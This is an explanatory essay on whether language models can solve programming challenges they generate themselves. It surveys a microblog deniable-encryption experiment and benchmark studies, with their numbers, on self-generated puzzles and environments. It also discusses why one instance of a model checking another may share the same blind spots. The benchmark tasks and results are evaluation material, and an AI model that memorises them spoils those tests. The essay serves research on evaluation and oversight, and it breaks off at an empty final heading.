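# Can a coding model solve the challenges it writes? Self-generated tasks and shared blind spots

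## The experiment that raised the question

A developer can ask one run of a large language model to write a programming challenge, then give the challenge to a second run of the same model to see whether it can solve it. Each run is called an *instance*. Instances share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which fix its behaviour), but each has its own context and no memory of what the others did. The instance that writes the challenge is the *generator*, and the one that attempts it, without seeing the generator's reasoning, is the *solver*. Researchers already train models this way. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), for example, pairs a proposer, which invents questions on a given topic, with a solver that tries to answer them, and trains both. Developers also have models write tests and reviews for other models' code. If a model can nearly always solve the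 challenges it writes, a hard exam for that model will probably have to come from another source.

An unsigned, undated microblog post, *Can Agents Utilize Humans to Beat Other Agents?*, raised the question more bluntly. Its author wanted to build a challenge that an AI agent could not solve, for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a community benchmark of hard computer tasks. The challenge involved decompilation and deobfuscation, in which the solver gets a compiled program without its readable source code, often with deliberately tangled logic, and has to work out what the program does.

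The author began by asking another instance of the same agent to design the challenge. The solver easily beat whatever it came up with. "Seemingly the manifold of challenges it can generate and it can solve are similar", the author wrote, adding that this was not too surprising. "Manifold" here loosely means a region among all possible challenges. The shared-manifold hypothesis is the claim that the region an agent can generate and the region it can solve are largely the same.

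### A human as a source of ideas

The author then wondered whether a person could give the generator an advantage. This attempt used Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic's Claude family, running in Claude Code. Claude Code is a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, files and a budget. The author told the generator that another Claude Code instance with the same model would beat anything it could produce, and that it should ask questions and use the human as a source of entropy (roughly, unpredictability).

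The generator took the request literally and asked for seed words to feed into the cryptography. After a correction, it asked for a concept to build a cipher around, and the author suggested cockatiel feathers. The two also settled on unusual bit sizes, 69 and 420.

The resulting cipher had mixing steps that somehow represented feathers, but it was a new mixture of older designs the author recognised. It shuffled data in an order that depended on the data, which the author likens to SHA-3 (a loose comparison, since SHA-3 shuffles bits in a fixed pattern). It chose among substitution tables in a way that recalled Blowfish, an older cipher whose tables depend on the key. It randomised its tables and shuffles each time the program was compiled. Its overall structure resembled an unbalanced Feistel network, which splits a block of data into unequal parts and repeatedly uses one to scramble the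 other.

The solver still solved the challenge, but it took a full hour instead of around five minutes. In that time it used subagents, ran code in an emulator and rewrote the decryption in both Python and Perl. The human's themes may explain the extra time, but so may the taunt, since the generator had also just been told that its work would not be good enough. No comparison run kept the taunt and left out the cockatiels.

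### The version that "sort of" worked

The author went back to ordinary prompting and told the generator to make further changes. The change that stopped the solver was deniable encryption, in which a single ciphertext decrypts to either a decoy message or the real secret, depending on a small difference in the procedure.

The small difference was in plain view. The program requested its decryption key from a remote server twice in a row. The second request mattered because the server did not always give the same response, but it looked like a harmless bug, since fetching the same value twice changes nothing. When the solver re-implemented the decryption, it left out the second request, got a reasonable-looking message, and stopped. Quarkslab's *defeating ai assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* reports the same habit. Engineers at the security company ran Claude Code on protected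 programs that they did not present as the model's own work, and found that it tended to stop at a plausible answer whether or not it had verified it.

Most of the credit for the trick belongs to the human, who planted the disguised bug and concedes that the agent succeeded only because it received the ideas directly. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model can outwit its own copy, and better evidence that a person and a model together can.

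The challenge may also have been unfair. A challenge needs a *verifier*, the program, model or person that decides whether the task is valid and whether an answer is correct. It should also come with a *reference solution*, an answer or program that counts as correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing one for every task, because it proves that the task can be solved and that the grading works. But a reference solution can work and still rely on hidden knowledge, as Bercovich (2026) warns in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, drawing on his time reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench. The person who wrote the task already knows the answer, so the solution goes straight to it, and nobody notices that the instructions never gave a solver the means to find it. Bercovich wants the reference solution to investigate the system first, as an agent would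 have to.

The double key request seems to partly meet that standard. The program contained both requests, and a solver that had access to the server and reproduced every step faithfully could have reached the real message. But if the instructions asked only for the decrypted text, the decoy satisfied them, and only the author's private knowledge made it wrong. The author gives neither the instructions nor a reference solution, and doesn't say whether the solver could contact the server while it worked.

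The rest of the evidence is just as thin. The author does not say how many challenges were in the first round or which model wrote them. The author labels the cockatiel experiment N=1 and does not report how many times a solver attempted the final version. No model other than Claude tried any of the challenges, so they may have been easy for Claude in particular or for every capable agent.

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* gives a closer look at the same model, covering a week of work in April 2026. Engineers had Opus 4.6 write protected programs and gave them to fresh Opus 4.6 instances to crack. One solver cracked a program in under 12 minutes for $2.56. The engineers and the generator then revised the program using the solver's record, and the next solver spent about 46 minutes and $8.83 without recovering the password. Here too, people steered the revisions. The solvers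 could only read the programs, not run them, and the project capped spending at $10 per program, so a solver that failed might have succeeded under looser limits.

### Generated challenges and solved challenges

Let G be the set of valid challenges that a model generates, and S the set of challenges that it solves at a fixed budget. These sets depend on what counts as valid and on the size of the budget.

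The word "valid" matters in G because anyone can defeat a solver with a question that has no answer or with tests that reject correct programs, and models do produce both by accident. *X-Coder* (2026), a project that generates programming problems for training, ran GPT-5-High on its problems to estimate how many might be unsolvable. On 3.07% of them, the model's program passed fewer than a fifth of the test cases. *X-Coder* treats these failures as signs of probable defects (ambiguity, missing information, wrong tests or impossibility), so they don't prove that a model can write problems beyond its abilities. GPT-5-High served as a stand-in for a strong solver, so the figure describes the quality of the problems, not how well a model solves its own.

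It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and throw out every task that a strong solver fails. The remaining tasks are then all solvable, so G falls inside S by construction. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the usual cause is a broken task. That is sensible advice for debugging a benchmark, but as a definition of validity it would settle the shared-manifold hypothesis before anyone ran an experiment. *Self-Questioning Language Models* comes close to the same circularity. When no outside answer is available, it treats the solver's own majority vote as correct, so a question that the solver reliably gets wrong looks like one it gets right. Evidence of validity has to come from something other than the solver's success, such as a reference solution that an independent verifier accepts.

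Whether a problem is in S depends on the model's thinking budget. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes a problem he took from his own work at Anthropic for a hiring test, which Claude helped him implement in under a day. Opus 4.5 made progress on it but missed the most efficient solution. Hume had nearly settled on the problem when he ran the model again with a longer thinking budget. This time it found the solution, which put the problem in S.

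The number of attempts matters in the same way. Suppose a single run solves a given challenge with probability *p*, at a stated limit on time and money. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which evaluators call pass@k. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*^*k*, or pass^k. When *p* = 0.1, the solver fails 90% of single attempts but has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. So the challenge belongs to S if one success in ten attempts is enough, but not if the first attempt has to succeed. Either criterion is acceptable, but a claim that a model "can't solve" something means little unless it states which one it uses.

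### Three readings of the hypothesis

"The two sets are largely the same" can mean at least three things:

- *Containment:* G lies wholly inside S. Every valid challenge the model generates is one it can solve.
- *The majority reading:* most of what the model generates lies in S. A valid challenge drawn at random from its output will probably be solvable, with exceptions.
- *Home advantage:* the model solves its own challenges more often than equally hard challenges written by others.

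Containment is the boldest of these claims and the easiest to refute, since one valid counterexample is enough. The deniable-encryption challenge would be a candidate if it were clearly valid and the model had thought of it unaided. Whether containment holds also depends on the prompt and on how long sampling continues. A generator prompted to "write a challenge" will produce different tasks from one prompted to "write something your copy cannot beat", and an exception becomes more likely as more tasks are sampled.

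The majority reading, that the model can solve most of the challenges it writes, allows for exceptions, but checking it requires a count. The microblog author's first round seems to support this reading, since "anything it came up with" sounds like the solver succeeded every time. But that phrase could describe three successes out of three or sixty out of sixty, and the second would justify much more confidence.

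Measuring home advantage requires a comparison group as well as a count, and a measure of difficulty that does not come from the model under test, such as the rate at which other models or people solve each task. Without such a control, a high solve rate may only mean that the model writes easy problems. A model that wrote only beginner exercises would satisfy the majority reading, but it would have no home advantage, because every other competent solver would also solve those exercises. Conversely, a model might solve 30% of its own hard challenges and 20% of equally hard ones by others, which would be a home advantage even though it could not solve most of the challenges it wrote.

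### Shared failures are a separate matter

All three readings are about successes, but people who want one instance of a model to check another usually worry that the checker will miss what the first instance missed. That depends on the model's *blind spots*, the kinds of task or fault on which it fails in nearly every run (*p* is close to zero in the notation above), so that trying again does not help.

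A low or middling average solve rate does not show that a model has a blind spot, because the same average can occur with or without one. Suppose two instances of one model each attempt 100 tasks and solve about 80. If every task has the same 80% chance of success, both instances will fail together on about 4 tasks, and retrying a failed task will often succeed. If instead the model always solves 80 of the tasks and never solves the other 20, both instances will fail on all 20, and a hundred more instances would not solve any of them.

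It takes more than a few runs to tell a blind spot from a task the model solves only some of the time. In a comment on the forum post *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, a reader reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent about $100 on the post's exercise without getting the right answer. Opus 4.6 had failed once at a high compute setting and once at a lower one. Those two failures could reflect a blind spot, but they would also occur about 44% of the time if the model solved the task one time in three.

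We can learn little about any of this from the overlap between G and S. A model might solve every challenge it writes and still have large blind spots among the tasks it doesn't write, where all its instances would fail together. Its record on its own challenges would look the same if its failures on those other tasks were scattered at random, with no blind spots.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Two instances can share a blind spot and the generator can still write challenges that fall within it, because writing a challenge takes different knowledge from solving it. Someone who hides a message, for example, already knows where it is. If solver after solver dropped the second key request, they would share a blind spot, and the challenge would be outside S. A model could also fail a third of its own challenges purely by chance, with different failures each time. It would then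 not reliably solve what it writes, even though a second instance could often solve the challenges the first one failed.

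## How often models solve challenges written by themselves and by others

Researchers have rarely asked a model to attempt its own challenges. More often, they have several models attempt one another's challenges but not their own. This shows how hard a model's challenges are for other solvers, but testing the three readings directly requires the model to attempt the challenges it wrote.

### Solvable problems that beat their own generator

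A single valid counterexample would refute containment, the idea that a model can solve every solvable problem it writes. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a group of such counterexamples from competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs that must produce the right output within a time limit. About 4.2% of the problems a language model wrote could be solved, but not by the model itself.

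The model wrote each new problem by adding, removing or changing conditions in a problem from Codeforces, a programming contest website. It then wrote two programs to solve it: an efficient reference solution and a brute-force solution, which is usually much slower but hard to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran both on a large set of generated tests and kept the problem only if the outputs matched on every test the brute-force program finished in time. This check raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%, and it isn't circular because it doesn't depend on any solver's success.

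About 6% of the accepted problems still have a wrong reference solution, which is more than the 4.2% that the model supposedly could not solve. The two groups may not overlap, and Zhou and colleagues write that other models or humans can solve the problems the model could not. But if some correct programs were rejected because the reference solution was wrong, the true share of unsolved problems is below 4.2%.

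The paper's main text also doesn't define "unable to solve". It gives the 4.2% figure without naming the model or stating the number of attempts or the limits on time and thinking. It is also unclear how a model could write a correct reference solution to a problem it couldn't solve. Seeing the original problem may have helped, or the model may have solved the new one once by luck and failed afterwards.

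About 5% more of the problems had a pass@1 between 0.1 and 0.5, so the model solved them on some attempts but not others. If "unable" means a pass@1 below 0.1, the model may occasionally solve some of the 4.2% too. A 5% chance per attempt gives about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and about 92% in fifty. Containment would then fail for a single attempt but might hold if the model gets many attempts. The majority reading looks safer, because if these two groups cover all the problems that gave the model trouble, it could solve around nine in ten of its own problems more than half the time.

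The model mostly created new problems by combining known algorithms or embedding them in familiar frameworks. Solving them depended more on specific knowledge and fiddly implementation than on a clever observation. On Codeforces' difficulty scale, the new problems were still about 334 points harder on average than the problems they started from, and those that counted as novel were 498 points harder.

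A generator's ratings of its own problems are a poor guide to their quality or novelty. Ratings from OpenAI's o3 model barely correlated with those of human experts on quality (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) or novelty (0.11). The experts agreed well with one another on quality (0.71), and o3 agreed about as well with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model (0.72). A second model's approval of a challenge may therefore show only that the two models rate problems similarly.

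### Own exercises against other models' exercises

Zhou and colleagues did not compare the model's success on its own problems with its success on equally hard problems by others, so their figures can't show that it does better on its own. Coppola, Perrotta and colleagues (2025), in *Certamen Artificialis Intelligentia*, made a similar comparison with four older models and much easier material. Each model wrote sets of 20 student-level programming exercises, and all four attempted every set, including their own, in Python, JavaScript and Java. The study counted an attempt as an error if the code had a syntax or formatting fault or gave the wrong output.

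| Generator | GPT-4 as solver | DeepSeek-R1 as solver | Qwen-Turbo as solver | Gemini 2.0 Flash as solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | **4.8%** | 5.6% | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | **6.4%** | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 8.9% | 8.3% | **8.3%** | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.8% | **8.9%** |

The same-model error rates, shown in bold, average 7.1%, and the other twelve average 7.55%. Each model appears once as generator and once as solver among the bold cells, so differences in the models' general skill and in the difficulty of their exercises roughly cancel out. The remaining gap is less than half a percentage point, and Coppola and colleagues give no margins of error. The direction of the gap also varies by model. GPT-4 made fewer errors on its own exercises than on those of the other three, while Gemini 2.0 Flash made more (8.9% against an average of 6.3%).

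About four-fifths of the errors were syntax or formatting faults, which have little to do with whether a model can solve an exercise. The models produced wrong outputs for 1.3% of their own exercises and 1.6% of the other models' exercises. Some of these wrong outputs may be the fault of the model that wrote the exercise, because an imprecise exercise can mislead a competent solver, and no person reviewed the exercises for ambiguity.

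The models solved most of the challenges they wrote and most of those written by others. Every solver succeeded at least 90% of the time, so a model could do only slightly better on its own challenges than on the rest.

### Problems from models that want to win

Models are more likely to write hard challenges when they are trying to. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) told 19 models that they were competing and had each write 30 mathematics problems with reference answers. Each model wrote a prompt for producing a hard problem in a given field, followed that prompt, and then rewrote the result to make it harder. Each model attempted every problem except its own, so the contest can't directly test containment or home advantage.

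A verifier, GPT-5.4 at high effort, examined each problem on which at least one solver's answer differed from the reference answer. It checked that the problem had a single well-defined answer and picked the correct one from the candidates. It excluded 11 of the 570 problems. GPT-5.4 was also a contestant, which could have biased its decisions. Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two verifiers agreed on 97.5% of the decisions to keep or exclude a problem. Neither verifier examined problems on which every solver matched the reference answer, so the check would have missed a wrong answer that all the models shared.

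To rate the contestants, Xu and colleagues used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each solver *m* an ability *s*ₘ and each problem *p* a difficulty *d*ₚ, and relates them to the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ₘ − *d*ₚ))

A solver whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on any problem. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all 10,062 attempts. A mild penalty keeps the difficulty finite for problems that everyone or no one solved. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems, with a cap on the credit for problems whose reference answer it got wrong.

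Even under these conditions, all the other contestants solved about 39% of the valid problems. How hard the rest were depended a good deal on the procedure. In a separate test with the four strongest authors, Xu and colleagues compared three ways of asking:

- With a direct request for a problem, the other models erred on 5.1% of attempts.
- When the author first wrote its own prompt, they erred on 9.5%.
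- When it also rewrote the problem to make it harder, they erred on 25.0%.

Letting the solvers run code lowered the last figure only to 21.1%. Faulty problems probably don't explain much of the increase, since the main contest used the full procedure and the verifier excluded only about 2% of the problems. A solver that solves every problem a generator writes on request, as in the microblog experiment, might therefore do noticeably worse once those problems are rewritten. These figures come only from pairs of different models, so they don't show whether the same holds when one model both writes and solves the problems.

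Stronger newcomers also wrote problems that earlier leaders could not solve. Of the problems by the two newest contestants, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.6% defeated at least one of the three previously best solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems by the other models. (Xu and colleagues count 275 problems by the newcomers, but two models write only 60 in one run, so this comparison probably draws on additional runs.) This result would be expected whether models write problems up to roughly the limit of their own ability or can write beyond it, because a weaker solver would fail in either case.

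### Solving one's own puzzles from scratch

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) tests models on challenges they wrote themselves, although its main contest also leaves out these attempts. Each challenge is a short Python function that takes an input and returns true or false, and a model solves it by finding an input that makes the function return true. Anyone can check a solution by running the function, so no model is needed as a judge.

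In a duel, two different models take turns as generator and solver for 14 rounds, and both can see how earlier rounds went. The generator submits a puzzle with its own solution. If that solution fails, the solver gets the point. If it works, the generator gets the point unless the solver also finds a solution, in which case the round is a draw. Henniger and Poesia entered 18 contestants, including low-effort versions of two models, and ran 918 duels, so each contestant wrote 714 puzzles.

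Opponents solved 55.6% of the puzzles and failed to solve 16.3%. On the remaining 28.2%, the generator's own solution was wrong. That share ranged from 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about half for Gemini 3 Flash and 95% for Qwen3-Coder. Many of the generators' errors were slips. Gemini 3.1 Pro built a puzzle on an equation that Fermat posed as a challenge in 1657 and recalled the theory correctly, but lost the round because it multiplied large numbers incorrectly. GPT-5.5 wrote a sound cryptographic puzzle but got one digit wrong in a 64-digit constant it reproduced from memory.

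These challenges are not valid members of G because they have no working reference solution, although in an everyday sense the model wrote them and could not solve them. Some may be solvable, as Fermat's equation certainly is, and others may have no solution.

After the duels, Henniger and Poesia gave each model its own valid puzzles in a fresh context, without the notes it made while writing them. The models solved 90.0% of these puzzles, compared with the 77.4% their opponents had solved.

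Containment fails here, at least for a single fresh attempt. The models missed around 920 puzzles of their own for which they had previously given a working solution. Opponents had solved 456 of those, so about half of the misses were demonstrably within another model's reach. The majority reading holds for every contestant, and the lowest rate, DeepSeek V3.2's, was 77.4%. Home advantage is harder to judge, as a selection of the contestants makes plain:

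| Model | Opponents' success on its puzzles | Its success on its own puzzles | Its success on opponents' puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.7% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% | 88.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 91.5% | 94.2% | 62.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.1% | 98.7% | 69.5% |
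| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 90.0% | 20.8% |

GPT-4o solved 90% of its own puzzles but only 21% of its opponents'. This gap reflects how easy its puzzles were rather than an advantage at solving its own work, since its opponents solved 99.4% of them. GPT-5.4 wrote the hardest puzzles in the contest and had more trouble with them than with its opponents' puzzles, nearly all of which it solved.

The gap between 90.0% and 77.4% is misleading for a related reason. Strong solvers tended to write the hard puzzles, so when models attempted their own puzzles, strong solvers got hard ones and weak solvers got easy ones. The Rasch formula can roughly correct for this. We can estimate the difficulty of a model's puzzles from its opponents' success on them, and the model's strength from its success on opponents' puzzles, then predict how often it would solve its own if authorship made no difference. The prediction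 across all 18 contestants is about 88%, which suggests that authorship explains perhaps two of the 12.6 points.

Some models solved more of their own puzzles than the formula predicts, and others solved fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 88%, compared with a prediction of about 74%, while GPT-5.4 solved 83%, compared with a prediction of about 94%. These differences are only suggestive, because the formula treats all of a model's puzzles as equally hard, which they aren't.

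Grok 4 Fast offers a cleaner comparison because two other models found its puzzles about as hard as GLM-5.2's. Henniger and Poesia had all three models attempt nearly all the valid puzzles outside the duels to measure difficulty independently. GPT-5.4 Nano solved 94% of both sets, and Qwen3.8 27B solved 90% of Grok's puzzles and 87% of GLM's. Grok 4 Fast had a sizeable advantage on its own puzzles, solving 92% of them but only 74% of GLM's.

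Some of it may come from the validity gate, which accepts a puzzle only if the generator's own solution works. 29% of Grok 4 Fast's solutions did not. The puzzles that passed are therefore weighted towards calculations that Grok 4 Fast can do, and the same is true of GLM-5.2's puzzles and its abilities. Any benchmark that uses the generator's own solutions as its reference solutions will have some of this bias.

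Any advantage models may have on their own puzzles doesn't seem to extend to puzzles by other models from the same company. After allowing for the strength of each generator and solver, Henniger and Poesia found an odds ratio of 1.03 for solving same-company puzzles, where 1 means no difference.

### One model at two effort settings

In both contests, some models competed as two entrants, one at high reasoning effort and one at low. Matches between these two versions are the closest the contests came to pitting a model against itself, since the versions presumably share weights and differ in how long they think. But the ratings and averages combine these matches with all the others, so we can't tell from them how often a low-effort solver beats a high-effort generator of the same model.

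In Henniger and Poesia's duels, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both worse at solving and generating puzzles at low reasoning effort than at high effort. GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of its opponents' valid puzzles at high effort and 89.3% at low effort. Its win rate as a generator fell much more, from 38.2% of rounds to 9.5%, mainly because two-thirds of its low-effort solutions to its own puzzles were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 92.0% to 85.5% as a solver and from 16.9% to 12.3% as a generator.

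The models solved about the same share of their own valid puzzles at high and low effort. GPT-5.5 solved 96.0% at high effort and 96.2% at low effort, while Opus 4.7 solved 91.5% at high effort and 92.8% at low effort. With less thinking, these models solved fewer puzzles, but they also wrote fewer valid puzzles or easier ones, so they could still solve about the same share of what they wrote. The share could well be lower if a model wrote puzzles at high effort and solved them at low effort.

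Results from the mathematics contest suggest how much solving ability falls at lower effort. Xu and colleagues convert abilities to a chess-style scale on which a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.4 rated 2268 as a solver at high effort and 1958 at low, so at high effort it had about six times the odds of solving a given problem. For Gemini 3 Flash the ratio was about fifty. Three of the four models that entered at both settings lost far fewer points as authors than as solvers. Gemini 3 Flash fell 680 points as a solver but only 175 as an author, so at low effort it was the weakest solver in the field but still wrote problems of about average difficulty. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by almost the same amount in both roles. A model that keeps much of its ability to write hard problems at low effort may well write problems that it can't solve at that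 setting.

### Coding agents that build environments

Mathematics problems and one-function puzzles are very different from the work of a coding agent, which uses tools and acts over many steps. In *Environment Duels*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models in their own harnesses, including Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each model wrote ten environments, which are Python programs with a hidden state, such as a failing cooling system with unreliable gauges. The solver reads text descriptions but never sees the code, and it wins if it reaches the goal within 24 actions. All nine models played every environment, including their own.

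Each author also wrote a hint and aimed for an environment that capable solvers would fail without the hint and pass with it. Success with a hint is useful evidence of validity because it shows that the task was possible within the rules. After the first round, the authors saw how solvers had played and revised their environments once. The success rate without a hint then fell from 84.9% to 78.5%, while the rate with a hint stayed near 92%.

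Jin and colleagues don't list the same-model success rates separately, but two of their other results put limits on them. Claude Opus 5 failed at least once on only ten of the 90 environments, and three other models wrote nine of those ten, so it failed on at most one of the ten it wrote itself. That fits the majority reading very well, but Claude Opus 5 did equally well on the fifty environments written by the other five models, so there is no sign that it does better on its own.

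Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, had more trouble. Its success rate on its own environments was 10 percentage points higher with the hint than without it, so it must have failed at least a tenth of its attempts without the hint. It succeeded on at least some of those when given the hint it had written earlier. These failures are exceptions to containment by a coding agent playing against itself. However, the sample is small (ten environments with four starting positions each), and the tasks are text games in which only the author writes the program.

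The study also found a few invalid environments that no simple check would catch. In three of 360 combinations of environment and starting position, all nine solvers failed without a hint. Two models with access to the source code each found a winning sequence for all three, but both judged the tasks invalid, and a manual review confirmed this. In one task, the solver had to plan deliveries around deadlines that it could see only after making the delivery, so it had no fair way to find the winning sequence. Bercovich describes the same fault in reference solutions that rely on hidden knowledge.

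### Generating and solving are partly separate skills

*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that the best solvers often don't write the hardest challenges, so writing a hard challenge doesn't take exactly the same ability as solving one. Eight models took turns setting a question for the other seven, which answered it and then graded one another's answers against the setter's reference answer. In programming, OpenAI's o3-mini did well on other models' questions but set some of the easiest questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in both roles.

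Peers gave these marks out of 100 for correctness, efficiency, readability and modularity, so a low average may partly reflect the graders' preferences. OpenAI's models gave an average of 79.94 points to answers from their own family and 70.94 to answers from other families. Guo and colleagues note that the gap could reflect favouritism or better answers. At least three people checked each question, and they found none unsolvable or inconsistent. As in the mathematics contest, no model answered its own questions.

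Xu and colleagues describe solving problems and writing them as partially decoupled skills. GPT-5.4 was their best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, which the other contestants solved 62.9% of the time on average. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of 19 as a solver and last as an author. Across all 19 contestants, the two rankings correlate at about 0.6, so better solvers tend to write harder problems, with many exceptions.

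The split is sharper among the coding agents. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the best solvers, but Jin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B wrote the hardest environments. They suspect that training matters more than size, since DeepSeek's developers report training their model heavily on tasks built by agents. The two best solvers also changed their environments less than most after seeing how others had played. They may have ignored useful feedback, or there may have been little to learn from watching weaker solvers.

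Henniger and Poesia, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.81 between success as a solver and success as a generator, and GPT-5.4 came first in both. Their scoring rules probably explain part of the difference. A generator in their duels scores nothing unless its own solution works, so arithmetic slips lower its score, and weak solvers make more of them. Jin and colleagues gave the models writing challenges tools, a review of their own work and several chances at repair, and measured difficulty only on environments that survived this process. Slips therefore mattered less, so a mediocre solver with a good idea for a trap could do well.

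Solving and writing challenges are separate skills, so the likely overlap between G and S varies by model. A model that solves well but writes easy challenges, as o3-mini seems to, will probably solve nearly all of them, and its high solve rate is then weak evidence of how hard its challenges could get. A model is more likely to fail its own challenges when they are hard relative to its solving ability. GPT-5.4 Mini, for instance, solved 84.5% of its opponents' valid puzzles in the duels but only 80.0% of its own.

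## Why a model's own challenges are usually within its reach

Models have mostly solved their own challenges when researchers let them try, even though writing and solving are partly separate skills. One possible reason is that a model builds its challenges out of techniques it already knows. Another is that the checks on drafts remove challenges the model can't solve. A model trying to write challenges that a copy of itself can't solve may also misjudge what the copy finds hard.

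### Familiar techniques

A generator's ideas come from its weights and its prompt. The competitive-programming problems that Zhou and colleagues collected mostly combined known algorithms in new ways, and the microblog author recognised most parts of the feather cipher. A solver with the same weights has the same techniques, so it can often recognise the parts and already has a method for each.

Prompts can also keep a generator's problems close to familiar ones. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, showed OpenAI's Codex model a random sample of existing Python puzzles, typically about 43 at a time, and had it write new ones. They wanted similar puzzles because they planned to train models on them and then test those models on held-out puzzles from the same collection. They note that hard puzzles of a very different kind might not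 have been useful for that. Starting from a very difficult problem doesn't necessarily produce a much harder one. Zhou and colleagues found that the model then had little room to change the problem and added little difficulty.

Recombination doesn't guarantee that the solver will succeed. The solver is given only the finished challenge and has to work out which parts the generator used. A combination can also be much harder than its parts, and the feather cipher did slow the solver down.

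Recombination also doesn't give a model much of an advantage on its own challenges, because other models know the same algorithms. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models from different developers. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Some of that agreement is chance (two models that each get 80% right, with unrelated errors, would agree 68% of the time), but it suggests that models find many of the same questions easy. If recombination is the main reason a model can solve its own challenges, other capable models should solve them nearly as often, which fits the small effect of authorship in *The Token Games*.

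### Filters that remove hard drafts

Someone has to check that a generated challenge is valid, and the easiest way is to have the model solve it. Haluptzok and colleagues first removed about half of the generated puzzles because they were duplicates, contained errors or had trivial answers, such as a whole number between −10 and 100. The model then made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and the researchers kept only puzzles with at least one solution that worked when they ran it. This removed every puzzle the model never solved, whether it was impossible or just too hard.

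This filter improved training. A small model trained on Codex's puzzles and checked solutions solved 38.2% of the test puzzles within 100 attempts, compared with 21.5% for the same model trained on unchecked pairs. But the filter also changes how to interpret a solve rate.

Let *p* again be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, this time on a given draft. Some drafts are easier than others, so *p* varies, and the average solve rate across all drafts is E[*p*]. Now suppose the validity gate accepts a draft only if an instance solves it once:

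1. A draft with solving chance *p* passes the gate with probability *p*, so the gate accepts a share E[*p*] of all drafts.
2. A fresh instance then attempts the accepted draft. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that both succeed is *p*², which averages E[*p*²] across all drafts.
3. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the solve rate on accepted drafts:

E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = E[*p*] + Var(*p*) / E[*p*]

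If every draft is equally hard, the variance on the right-hand side is zero and the gate changes nothing. The more the drafts differ in difficulty, the more the gate raises the solve rate.

Suppose that 70% of a model's drafts are easy for it (*p* = 0.95) and 30% are hard (*p* = 0.2).

| | Before the gate | After the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy drafts | 70% | 91.7% |
| Share of hard drafts | 30% | 8.3% |
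| Average solve rate | 72.5% | 88.8% |

The same model generated the drafts in both columns. It would fail nearly a third of them four times out of five, but someone who saw only the accepted drafts might conclude that it rarely writes hard challenges. A high self-solve rate may therefore result from the filter rather than from an inability to write them.

The size of the effect depends on how strict the gate is. If a draft needs two successes out of two attempts, the solve rate on accepted drafts rises to 93.6%. If it needs only one success in 128 attempts, as in Haluptzok and colleagues' procedure, nearly all the hard drafts in this example get through and the rate stays at 72.5%. But even the lenient gate removes every draft in a blind spot, where *p* is zero, and those drafts would be counterexamples to containment however many attempts the solver got.

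Selection probably also raised the models' solve rate on their own puzzles in *The Token Games*, which required the generator to supply a working solution. The formula doesn't give the size of that effect, because a generator can build a puzzle around an answer that a fresh solver would have to find.

Filters can also remove hard draft problems without requiring a correct solution. *QueST* (2025), a method for training models to write difficult coding problems, samples programs that attempt each problem and discards the problem if more than half of their test outputs are missing because the code failed to run. This removes broken problems, but it would also remove a sound problem that was hard enough to make most of the programs crash. *QueST* then estimates difficulty from how much the sampled outputs disagree, so it would rate a problem as easy if every program gave the same wrong output.

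When no outside answer exists, it is hard to avoid relying on the solver. *Self-Questioning Language Models* rejects the alternative of having the proposer supply the answer, because the proposer and solver share weights and are equally likely to be wrong. In its arithmetic and algebra tasks, the proposer gets no reward if the solver's sampled answers are all different. For code, the proposer writes unit tests and gets no reward if the solver's program passes none of them. Both rules discourage impossible questions, but they also discourage solvable ones that are beyond the solver's ability.

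### Predicting one's own failures

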